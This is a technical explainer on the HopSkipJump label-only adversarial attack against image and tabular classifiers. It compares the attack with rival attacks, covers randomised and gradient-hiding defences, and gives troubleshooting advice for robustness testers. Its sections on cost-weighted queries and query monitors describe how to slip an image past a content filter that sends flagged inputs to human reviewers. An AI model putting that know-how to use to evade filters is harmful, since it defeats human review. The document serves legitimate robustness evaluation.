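For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues cite an average L2 distance of 0.33 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Targeted HopSkipJump reached a similar distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, without access to the network's internals.

On ImageNet, the white-box attack's average distance was 0.96. Untargeted HopSkipJump matched this after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but its goal was easier. Targeted HopSkipJump's distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, more than eleven times as large. The comparison also slightly favours HopSkipJump because its figures are medians while the white-box figure is an average, and a few very difficult images can raise an average without changing the median.

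When a tester has a working gradient, a white-box attack will usually find smaller perturbations on large images than HopSkipJump, and find them sooner. HopSkipJump is more useful for checking whether the gradient can be trusted.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three defended networks on MNIST, where they considered defences such as adversarial training most effective. One network was trained with defensive distillation and another was adversarially trained. The third adds random noise to its inputs, which causes separate problems for the attack's binary search.

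Distillation can hide the gradient by making a network's raw outputs very large. Suppose the outputs for two classes are 5 and 3, which the network converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying both outputs by 100 reduces the second probability to about $10^{-87}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the probabilities. But the first class still has the larger output, so the label doesn't change.

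Scaling the network's outputs changes no input's label, so the decision boundary stays where it was. With the same random numbers, HopSkipJump would send the same queries to both versions of the network, get the same answers and stop at the same distance. A real distilled network has gone through a second round of training, so its boundary may have moved. If it has, the attack measures the new distance to the boundary, and the missing gradient does not distort the measurement.

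Within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled the distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Within an L2 distance of 3.0, it succeeded on 91% of images with 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it performed about as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack under both norms. The Boundary Attack produced no successful examples with 1,000 queries, but it caught up with HopSkipJump under L2 when given enough queries.

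Chen and colleagues also attacked a model that has no gradient. The model sets each MNIST pixel to 1 if the pixel is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise, then classifies the result with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. They tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

The label of such a model can change only when a pixel crosses the threshold, so the decision boundary consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to one pixel's axis. Each face has a normal direction even though the model has no gradient. Random probes can detect that direction because the label depends on whether a probe raises or lowers the corresponding pixel.

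With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. This limit is loose, because an attacker could switch on every dark pixel in an image without exceeding it. Raising all 784 pixels of a black image by 0.1 gives a distance of only 2.8.

The result for the threshold of 0.5 is stronger evidence. At that threshold, a distance of 3 can switch at most 36 black pixels, less than 5% of the image. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 with 3,000 queries, and 25,000 queries brought 99% of images within that distance. The Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

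These tests covered only untargeted L2 attacks. L-infinity would have been a poor measure because more than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and each of those must change by at least 0.4 to cross the 0.5 threshold.

### Adversarial training, and why a failed attack proves little

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Unlike the defences above, it can move the decision boundary away from the original images, in which case a label-only attack must also make larger changes to cross it.

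The adversarially trained MNIST network was much harder to fool. With 50,000 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for the white-box attack BIM. HopSkipJump reduced the network's accuracy to 87.58%, close to the lowest that white-box attacks had achieved at the time.

At least 3.6% of the images must have withstood BIM but not HopSkipJump. A tester who ran only BIM would have counted these images as robust, even though BIM had full access to the network. This is a good reason to run a label-only attack as well as a white-box one.

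Anyone can check a successful HopSkipJump attack by querying the model once with the adversarial example. When the attack fails, a tester learns only that this search found nothing within its query limit, and a different search may succeed. For instance, in targeted L-infinity tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Yuan and colleagues report a success rate of 1.2% for HopSkipJump and 5.7% for GuidedRay, with the same reference image and 5,000 queries.

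Khine and colleagues found a larger gap under L2. They attacked two vision transformer (ViT) ImageNet classifiers, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The table gives median distances for untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Ordinary ViT | Adversarially trained ViT |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.75 | 8.71 |
| Sign-OPT | 3.43 | 3.96 |
| CGBA | 1.40 | 1.34 |

The defended network appears more than twice as robust as the ordinary one when measured with HopSkipJump, about 15% more robust with Sign-OPT, and no more robust with CGBA. The two networks may differ in more than their training, but all three attacks targeted the same pair, so the difference in results comes from the attacks.

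CGBA had the advantage of searching only smooth patterns, which have far fewer dimensions than the full image. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sign-OPT lacked this advantage, and its adversarial examples on the defended network were still less than half as far from the original as HopSkipJump's.

The medians also understate the effect of adversarial training. CGBA's mean distance doubled, from 1.71 to 3.44, so some images became much harder to attack.

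### Later attacks that reuse the direction estimate

Several later attacks keep HopSkipJump's random probes and change only what happens after the attack estimates the normal direction. The best known are *CGBA* and the Tangent Attack, which Ma, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021).

HopSkipJump steps from the current boundary point along the estimated normal, then moves toward the original image, $x^\star$. The Tangent Attack takes a step of the same length in a different direction. It moves to the point where a line from $x^\star$ is tangent to a hemisphere centered on the boundary point, with the step size as its radius. CGBA searches for the point where the label changes along a semicircle that runs from the boundary point to $x^\star$ and bulges in the direction of the estimated normal.

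In the earlier example of a flat wall 3 units from $x^\star$, HopSkipJump started on the wall 5 units from $x^\star$, took a step of 3 units along the exact normal and returned to the wall 3.6 units from $x^\star$. With a step of the same length, the Tangent Attack returns at 3.1 units. CGBA returns at exactly 3, because a semicircle whose diameter runs from $x^\star$ to any point on a flat wall crosses the wall at the point nearest $x^\star$.

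The three attacks perform much more similarly when the estimate of the normal is poor. Each one moves only in the plane that contains $x^\star$, the boundary point and the estimated direction. If the boundary is flat, this plane meets it in a straight line, and the attacks differ only in where on that line they end up. CGBA finds the point on the line closest to $x^\star$, which HopSkipJump would also reach if it happened to choose the best step size.

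In the earlier examples with 100 probes, using the best step size hardly changes the result on a CIFAR-10 image, but on a 224×224 image it makes the attack end slightly closer to $x^\star$ instead of farther away. An iteration of CGBA never ends farther from $x^\star$ than it began, because every point on its semicircle is at least as close to $x^\star$ as the iteration's starting point.

The Tangent Attack's advantage also shrinks as the steps get shorter. The estimated direction is usually almost perpendicular to the line from $x^\star$ to the boundary point. If the step is a fraction $\eta$ of that line's length, HopSkipJump turns the line by $\arctan\eta$ and the Tangent Attack turns it by $\arcsin\eta$. These angles are 35° and 45° in the second iteration but 8.05° and 8.13° by the 50th, when the two attacks take almost the same path.

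Improving the estimate itself helps more. Ma and colleagues tested this by combining the tangent step with QEBA's smooth probes. The table gives mean L2 distances for targeted attacks with 10,000 queries on two ImageNet networks.

| Attack | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 16.9 | 30.4 |
| HopSkipJump's probes, tangent step | 15.4 | 25.6 |
| QEBA's smooth probes, HopSkipJump's step | 11.5 | 18.4 |
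| QEBA's smooth probes, tangent step | 10.8 | 17.8 |

Changing the step reduced HopSkipJump's distance by 9% on ResNet-101 and 16% on Inception-v3. Changing the probes reduced it by 32% and 39%.

Other attacks build on the estimator. According to Xu and colleagues, SQBA combines it with gradients from a substitute model. Khine and colleagues' attack, LGC, runs CGBA's semicircular search inside an autoencoder. SurFree and the Triangle Attack use their queries to test directions chosen by geometry rather than to estimate the normal.

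### What makes two results comparable

Papers on new attacks often omit strong competitors, as Mahmood and colleagues point out in *Back in Black*. Their survey collects the results that 20 attack papers reported on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also explains when these results can be compared fairly, which depends on the kind of attacker each paper assumed and the constraints on that attacker.

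Success rates often cause confusion because papers define success differently. In its untargeted ImageNet tests, *CGBA* counts an attack as successful if the L2 distance is at most 2.5. Xu and colleagues set the limit at $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, which is 12.3 for a 224×224 image and 16.4 for a 299×299 image. A HopSkipJump run that ends at a distance of 8 fails by the first definition but succeeds by the second.

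Distances avoid this problem, but they also vary between studies. HopSkipJump's results on CIFAR-10 are consistent, however. *CGBA* gives median untargeted distances of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.14 against an 18-layer ResNet after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, and Chen and colleagues reported 0.56, 0.21 and 0.13 against a 20-layer ResNet.

The ImageNet results agree much less closely. Against a ResNet-50, Khine and colleagues report median untargeted distances for HopSkipJump of 23.9 after 1,000 queries and 5.8 after 5,000, about two and a half times the original figures. Differences in the network's weights, the images, the starting points or the code could contribute. Results differ even between two studies with an author in common. On Inception-v4 with 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's mean untargeted distance was 8.9 in the Tangent Attack paper and 11.7 in Xu and colleagues' later comparison.

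Comparing HopSkipJump's distances with another attack's is useful only when the same researchers ran both attacks on the same images.

### Where it ranks on small images

Ma and colleagues ran such a comparison on four CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 images and up to 10,000 queries. They gave HopSkipJump the same initial batch size and search threshold as their own Tangent Attack. In untargeted runs, the two attacks finished within about 1% of each other on every network. Sign-OPT was 8% to 11% ahead of HopSkipJump on two wide ResNets, level with it on a third network and well behind on the fourth.

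*CGBA* continues the comparison to 20,000 queries, with every attack searching the full image. The table gives median distances on a 40-layer wide ResNet.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.739 | 0.123 | 4.03 | 0.244 |
| Tangent Attack | 0.714 | 0.125 | 3.74 | 0.250 |
| SurFree | 0.493 | 0.119 | – | – |
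| CGBA | 0.498 | 0.115 | 6.22 | 0.231 |
| CGBA-H | 0.537 | 0.116 | 2.69 | 0.238 |

CGBA-H is a version of CGBA for strongly curved boundaries. At 1,000 queries, the best rival's adversarial examples were about a third closer to the original images than HopSkipJump's for both goals. By 20,000 queries, they were only 5% or 6% closer. HopSkipJump is still nearly as good as these later attacks for testing robustness on small images with a generous query budget.

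### Where it ranks on large images

The Tangent Attack paper also covers four ImageNet networks. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the mean distances for HopSkipJump and the Tangent Attack were again within about 2% of each other, and both attacks beat Sign-OPT on all four networks. In targeted attacks, the Tangent Attack's mean distance was 9% to 16% smaller than HopSkipJump's.

Ma and colleagues loosened the search threshold by a factor of 1,000 for these ImageNet runs. If their code ties the probe radius to the threshold, as HopSkipJump's formula does, the probes were also 1,000 times longer. That would have protected both attacks from the 32-bit rounding problem.

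In 2025, Xu and colleagues published a broader comparison that ran 13 existing attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against two networks, Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. All attacks had the same query limits and, for each target class, the same starting image. The table gives mean L2 distances for some of the attacks, after 10,000 queries for untargeted runs and 20,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | What it searches or uses | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
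|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | full image | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Tangent Attack | full image | 11.69 | 17.32 | 10.51 | 12.89 |
| Sign-OPT | full image | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| SurFree | full image | 13.82 | 23.15 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
| CGBA-H | fewer dimensions | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| QEBA | fewer dimensions | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT-S | fewer dimensions, momentum | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
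| PARS-OPT | two substitute models, momentum | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

The last two are Xu and colleagues' own attacks. HopSkipJump's rank among the 13 existing attacks depends on the network and on whether the attack is targeted. In untargeted runs, it ranked tenth on Inception-v4 and eighth on Swin. Among the 11 attacks that could also run with a target, it ranked ninth on Inception-v4 but third on Swin.

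Among attacks that search the full image without a substitute model, HopSkipJump is about average. Attacks that search fewer dimensions or use other models can do much better. QEBA's mean distance on Inception-v4 was less than a third of HopSkipJump's in untargeted runs and less than half in targeted ones, and the two attacks differ mainly in how they draw their probes. A tester already running HopSkipJump on large images could therefore improve results a lot by changing only the probes to smooth ones.

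Khine and colleagues (2026) found a different order, using 200 images per network and up to 10,000 queries. On a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump had an untargeted median of 3.4, better than CGBA's 5.3. In targeted runs its median was 18.2, compared with 50.9 for CGBA-H and 74.1 for CGBA. Sign-OPT did slightly better than HopSkipJump in untargeted runs, at 3.1, but far worse in targeted ones. The researchers' own attack, LGC, did better in both, with medians of 1.8 untargeted and 11.2 targeted. On the ordinary ViT, CGBA was well ahead of HopSkipJump in untargeted runs, and CGBA-H was slightly ahead in targeted ones.

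CGBA probably did poorly in the targeted test because the boundary of a single class curves sharply. The *CGBA* paper warns that this curvature makes the attack perform badly in targeted ImageNet runs with few queries, and it recommends CGBA-H for that case. But CGBA-H also lost to HopSkipJump on the ResNet-50, although it beat HopSkipJump on both of Xu and colleagues' networks at the same budget.

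The settings of the rival attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Khine and colleagues started CGBA and LGC with batches of 30 probes, while HopSkipJump's usual first batch has 100. When Ma and colleagues varied this setting for targeted Tangent Attack runs on a ResNet-50, smaller first batches generally did better, although 5 probes were too few. Published rankings do not carry over reliably from one network to another, so a tester choosing between these attacks should first try each on a few dozen of the target network's images, with the same starting points and query limit.

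## When the attack fails or gives a misleading result

HopSkipJump assumes that the same input always gets the same label, that every query counts equally, that input values can change by tiny amounts, and that every answer is a class. If any of these assumptions is false, the attack can stall or return a distance that does not measure robustness. Failed starts and differences between toolkits can cause the same symptoms, so a tester should rule those out first.

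### Models that give random labels

Some models add noise to their inputs or draw their answers at random, so the same input can get different labels. The binary search works poorly on these models because it never returns to a part of the line it has ruled out.

In the earlier example, the search starts 16 units from $x^\star$ and the boundary is at $\alpha = 0.3$. The first midpoint, 0.5, is adversarial. If the model happens to give it the original label, the search discards everything below 0.5 and ends there, 8 units from $x^\star$ instead of 4.8. An error at the next midpoint, 0.25, does more harm. That point is not adversarial, but the error makes the search accept it and return it as a boundary point. Nearly all the probes around it then get the original label, so they give no information about the normal direction.

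If 5% of labels are wrong, an 18-query search on a CIFAR-10 image has a 60% chance of containing at least one error. The direction estimate is much less sensitive to wrong labels. Errors at a rate $\varepsilon$ shrink the useful part of the average by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. For the same accuracy, the attack then needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many probes, which is 23% more at an error rate of 5% and 56% more at 10%.

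Chen and colleagues found that the attack's convergence was unstable against region-based classification, the noise-adding defence in their MNIST tests. The defence picks random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each with an ordinary network and returns the majority label. Near the boundary the vote is almost tied, so the label depends on which points the defence draws. The researchers stabilised the convergence by raising the search threshold $\theta$ to 0.01.

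The usual L2 threshold $\theta$ for MNIST is about 0.00005. Raising it to 0.01 shortens each search from 15 queries to 7 by removing the last queries, which are made where the vote is closest. The tester must also increase the probe length $\delta$ by the same factor to keep the ratio of $\delta$ to $\theta$ unchanged.

With the higher threshold and 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as BPDA, a white-box attack tailored to such defences. HopSkipJump converged slightly more slowly than it did on ordinary models.

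### How PopSkipJump handles noise

PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed for models with random outputs, replaces the binary search with a statistical one and adjusts the number of probes to the noise. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Let $x$ be the position on the line from the adversarial point, at 0, to the original, at 1. The attack assumes that the chance of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve,

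$$p(x)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(s(x-z)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}.$$

Here $z$ is the boundary, where both outcomes are equally likely, $s$ is the steepness of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate far from the boundary.
2. It starts by treating all values of $z$, $s$ and $\varepsilon$ in a chosen range as equally likely. It then repeatedly queries the point whose label should give the most information about them and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A wrong label shifts the estimate, but later labels can correct it.
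3. It calculates the cosine that HopSkipJump's batch would reach on a model without noise, then uses the cosine formula given earlier to find how many probes will match it. Noise makes the labels depend less on a probe's movement along the normal, so it needs more probes.
4. It takes the full step without halving it. The step may end on the wrong side of the boundary, so the next search covers a line 1.5 times as long.

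PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes. On MNIST, their radius is 28% of the distance to the original image. If the label probabilities change gradually across a wide band, a tiny probe barely alters them. Within that band, making the probes ten times longer cuts the number needed by a factor of about 100.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on 500 MNIST images, using a network whose output labels they randomly replaced at a fixed rate. The table gives median distances relative to HopSkipJump's result without noise. Because a noisy attack can return a point on the wrong side of the boundary, they measured the distance to the boundary in the direction of each returned point, using model scores hidden from the attack.

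| Attack | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | Median queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.00 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | 0.97 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 17,856 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.75 | 26 | 26 | 27,561 |

Querying the model three times and taking the majority label lowers a 5% error rate to 0.7%. Even so, a search that needs 15 of these majority labels contains an error about one time in ten, and a run has dozens of searches. With noise, PopSkipJump needed about 25% more queries than without it, and the distance between its adversarial examples and the original inputs grew by only 5%.

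### Why a randomised defence can look robust

Replacing labels at random does not move the boundary between the most likely labels, but it does cause errors in the attack. These errors alone increase the measured distance, so a tester who ran the unmodified attack on the network with 5% wrong labels would report that it was 3.5 times as robust as the original.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that switch off random units in the network, add Gaussian noise to the input, or crop and resize the image at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found adversarial examples at almost the same distance from the original images as HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the defences. The researchers concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against attacks that use only predicted labels.

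Randomness can still increase the number of queries an attack needs. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump may need a million queries for one image. A defender can therefore reasonably claim that noise combined with a strict query limit slows an attacker down, but not that noise alone increases the size of the changes needed to fool the model.

Random labels can also make a model look weaker than it is. If 5% of queries on the unchanged original randomly return a wrong label, those queries will look like successful attacks. A tester should query each final output many times and count it as adversarial only if the wrong label is the most common one.

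### When some queries cost more than others

A query count weights all queries equally, but some can be much riskier for the attacker. For example, a content filter might send every image it flags to a human reviewer. About half of HopSkipJump's probes still get the original label, so an attacker trying to pass off a prohibited image as harmless would send all of those probes to the reviewer.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, adapted HopSkipJump and three related attacks to queries with unequal costs. Their framework assigns a cost of $c$ to each query that gets the original label and 1 to every other query, then minimises the total cost instead of the number of queries.

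The first change makes the search test a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the adversarial end toward the original, instead of the midpoint. At $c=9$ this is a tenth of the way. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, only one query in ten gets the expensive label, and the average cost per query falls from 5 to 1.8. Most queries now rule out less of the line, so the search needs more of them. At $c=1$ the method is ordinary binary search. On 100 ImageNet images with $c=1{,}000$, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the new search when both ran inside GeoDA, a related attack.

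The second change moves the centre of the probes away from the original and into the adversarial region, where most labels are cheap. Expensive labels become rarer, so the estimate gives them more weight. If a share $p$ of the labels is cheap, each cheap label has weight $1-p$ and each expensive one has weight $-p$. These weights are half the values that HopSkipJump gets by subtracting the average label, and the factor of two disappears when the attack rescales the estimate. The deliberate offset from the boundary is therefore the only new part of this change.

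The earlier table of offsets shows when this is worthwhile. At $k=2$, only 2.3% of the probes get the expensive label, but the attack needs 4.9 times as many probes for the same accuracy. If $c=100$, that offset lowers the cost of an estimate by about two-thirds. If $c=2$, even the best offset saves only about 5%.

The measured gains follow the same pattern. The table gives median L2 distances for HopSkipJump on one ImageNet classifier, with and without both changes.

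| Cost of an original-label query | Total cost allowed | Unmodified | With both changes | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 5% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 14% |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 48% |

On a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, the distance fell from 4.21 to 2.06 at a cost ratio of 100 and from 22.46 to 10.74 at 1,000. Most of the gain came from changing the probes, because they use most of the budget. At a ratio of 100, changing only the probes reduced the distance to 2.19, while changing only the search reduced it to 3.88.

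Salmani and colleagues also report a drop in distance from 18.3 to 2.7 on ViT-B/32 at a ratio of 2, but this result is hard to trust. If half of all queries are expensive, the unmodified attack had about 6,700 queries in that test and only 3,000 in the test at a ratio of 100. Yet it reached a distance of 4.21 in the test with fewer queries. More queries should not have made the distance four times as large, so something else probably differed between the runs.

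The method assumes the boundary is flat near the probes. It also adds a setting, which the researchers chose using 20 images, for how quickly the line from the original image becomes perpendicular to the boundary. Even so, the results at high cost ratios are large enough to matter. If a defender argues that HopSkipJump would trigger too many reviews to be practical, a tester should check that argument with a version of the attack that accounts for the costs.

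### Data with categories

HopSkipJump's probes make sense only if every input value can change slightly in either direction. This is roughly true of pixels but not of categories. Suppose a payment record stores its type in three columns, with (1, 0, 0) for card, (0, 1, 0) for cash and (0, 0, 1) for transfer. A probe might turn card into (1.002, −0.001, 0.003), which is not a valid payment type. The nearest valid alternative to card is 1.41 units away.

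If a model trained on categorical data accepts any numbers as input, HopSkipJump can find an "adversarial example" that could never occur as a real record. If the software instead rounds each record to the nearest valid one before classifying it, a small probing change to the record changes no category, so it gives no information about how a category affects the label.

Storing a category as a single number does not help. If card is 1, cash is 2 and transfer is 3, the attack treats cash as halfway between the other two. Renumbering the types would change the estimated direction even though the payments would be the same. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) likewise calls the derivative with respect to an unordered category "arbitrary at best".

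*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied the unmodified attack to 1,000 records of network traffic, in which one feature gives the state of each connection. In a valid record, one of that feature's columns is 1 and the rest are 0, but the attack produced values as high as 247,739 in them. This could happen if the attack used the same allowed range for every column, as Holistic AI's code does. A constrained version of the attack produced valid categories and took little extra time.

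Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues note in *Boundary on the Table* (2025) that HopSkipJump works well on continuous data such as images but needs careful adaptation for categorical data. Their label-only attack changes numerical values within their valid ranges and replaces one category with another. After a binary search finds an adversarial record, the attack moves the most influential features back toward their original values and rounds categories to valid ones.

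The adapted attack that Kazoom and colleagues tested succeeded more than 95% of the time on each of eight models and five datasets. Categorical features alone therefore do not make a model robust, even if an attack designed for images fails on them. The researchers did not run HopSkipJump, so their result does not show how much the adaptation helps.

A simpler remedy is to keep HopSkipJump and correct its points. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) describes a version that moves every feature to its closest legitimate value during the binary search. The correction must come before the query, because correcting only the final output may move it back across the boundary, where it no longer fools the model.

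Valid records can still give misleading distances. Changing a category in the payment example adds 1.41 to the L2 distance, while a small change to a number adds almost nothing. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that L2 attacks that use gradients perform poorly on data that mixes categories and numbers, and that one of them, DeepFool, changed mostly numerical features. HopSkipJump minimises the same distance, so it probably has a similar bias. A tester should weight each change by how hard it would be for a real attacker to make.

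Decision trees, which are common for this kind of data, are less of a problem for HopSkipJump than categories are. According to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), the score-based attack ZOO fails on XGBoost models because their scores are constant within each region, which makes its gradient estimates close to zero. HopSkipJump does not use scores, and it worked on the random forest in the earlier tests.

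### Systems that refuse to answer or watch for similar queries

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every label-only attack needs to query the model near its decision boundary. They write that such attacks may work poorly if a system limits these queries or returns "unknown" when its confidence is low.

An "unknown" label creates a second boundary, so a tester must decide which one to measure. Toolkits usually count any label other than the original as a success in an untargeted run. Suppose a model starts answering "unknown" at a distance of 2 and gives a wrong class only from a distance of 3. The toolkit would report 2, the distance to a refusal. Counting "unknown" as a failed attack would give 3, the distance to an error. Both distances are useful, so the report should give them separately.

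Chen and colleagues also note that a system may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and filter them out. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a monitor of this kind flagged nearly all runs of the existing hard-label attacks they compared, though monitoring is not a complete defence. If a monitor blocks a run, the tester learns something about the monitor but not how close the model's boundary is. A tester who owns the system should therefore measure the model with monitoring switched off and test the monitor separately.

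### Matching the symptom to the cause

If the attack keeps halving its step size without ever finding an adversarial point, the boundary point it is stepping from is usually not adversarial. A tester can stop after 30 halvings, when the step is about a billionth of its original length, and query the boundary point again.

Increasing the batch size may not help when the distance stops falling. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's usual batch sizes by up to five, the attack got closer to the original in each iteration, but it did no better for the same total number of queries.

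If results vary with the random seed, the tester should first query the model 100 times with the same boundary point. The boundary is the best place to check because a noisy model may give consistent labels far from it. If the labels differ, the model's output is random. If they all agree, the variation probably comes from the attack's own random probes and starting points.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check | What to do |
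|---|---|---|---|
| The distance is stuck | A local minimum, one-sided batches, a low cap on batch size, or a run that has converged | The average label of each batch, and the result from a different starting image | Correct one-sided batches or raise the cap; otherwise try several starts and another attack |
| All probes get +1 | The search stopped too far from the boundary for the probe radius, or rounding removed the probes | The ratio of $\delta$ to $\theta$, and how many input values a probe changes after rounding | Lower $\theta$ or raise $\delta$; if rounding is the cause, raise both |
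| All probes get −1 | A wrong label misled the search, or the starting point was never adversarial | Repeated queries at the boundary point and the starting point | Use PopSkipJump for a random model; otherwise replace the starting point |
| Halving never ends | The boundary point is not adversarial | The label of that point, queried again | Stop after 30 halvings, then correct the start or allow for noise |
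| Results vary with the seed, and labels are random | The model or its defence adds noise | 100 queries at one boundary point | Use PopSkipJump, and confirm each output with repeated queries |
| Results vary with the seed, and labels are consistent | Different local minima, different starting points, or too few queries | Several runs from the same start, then a longer run | Keep the smallest distance for each image, and report the number of runs |
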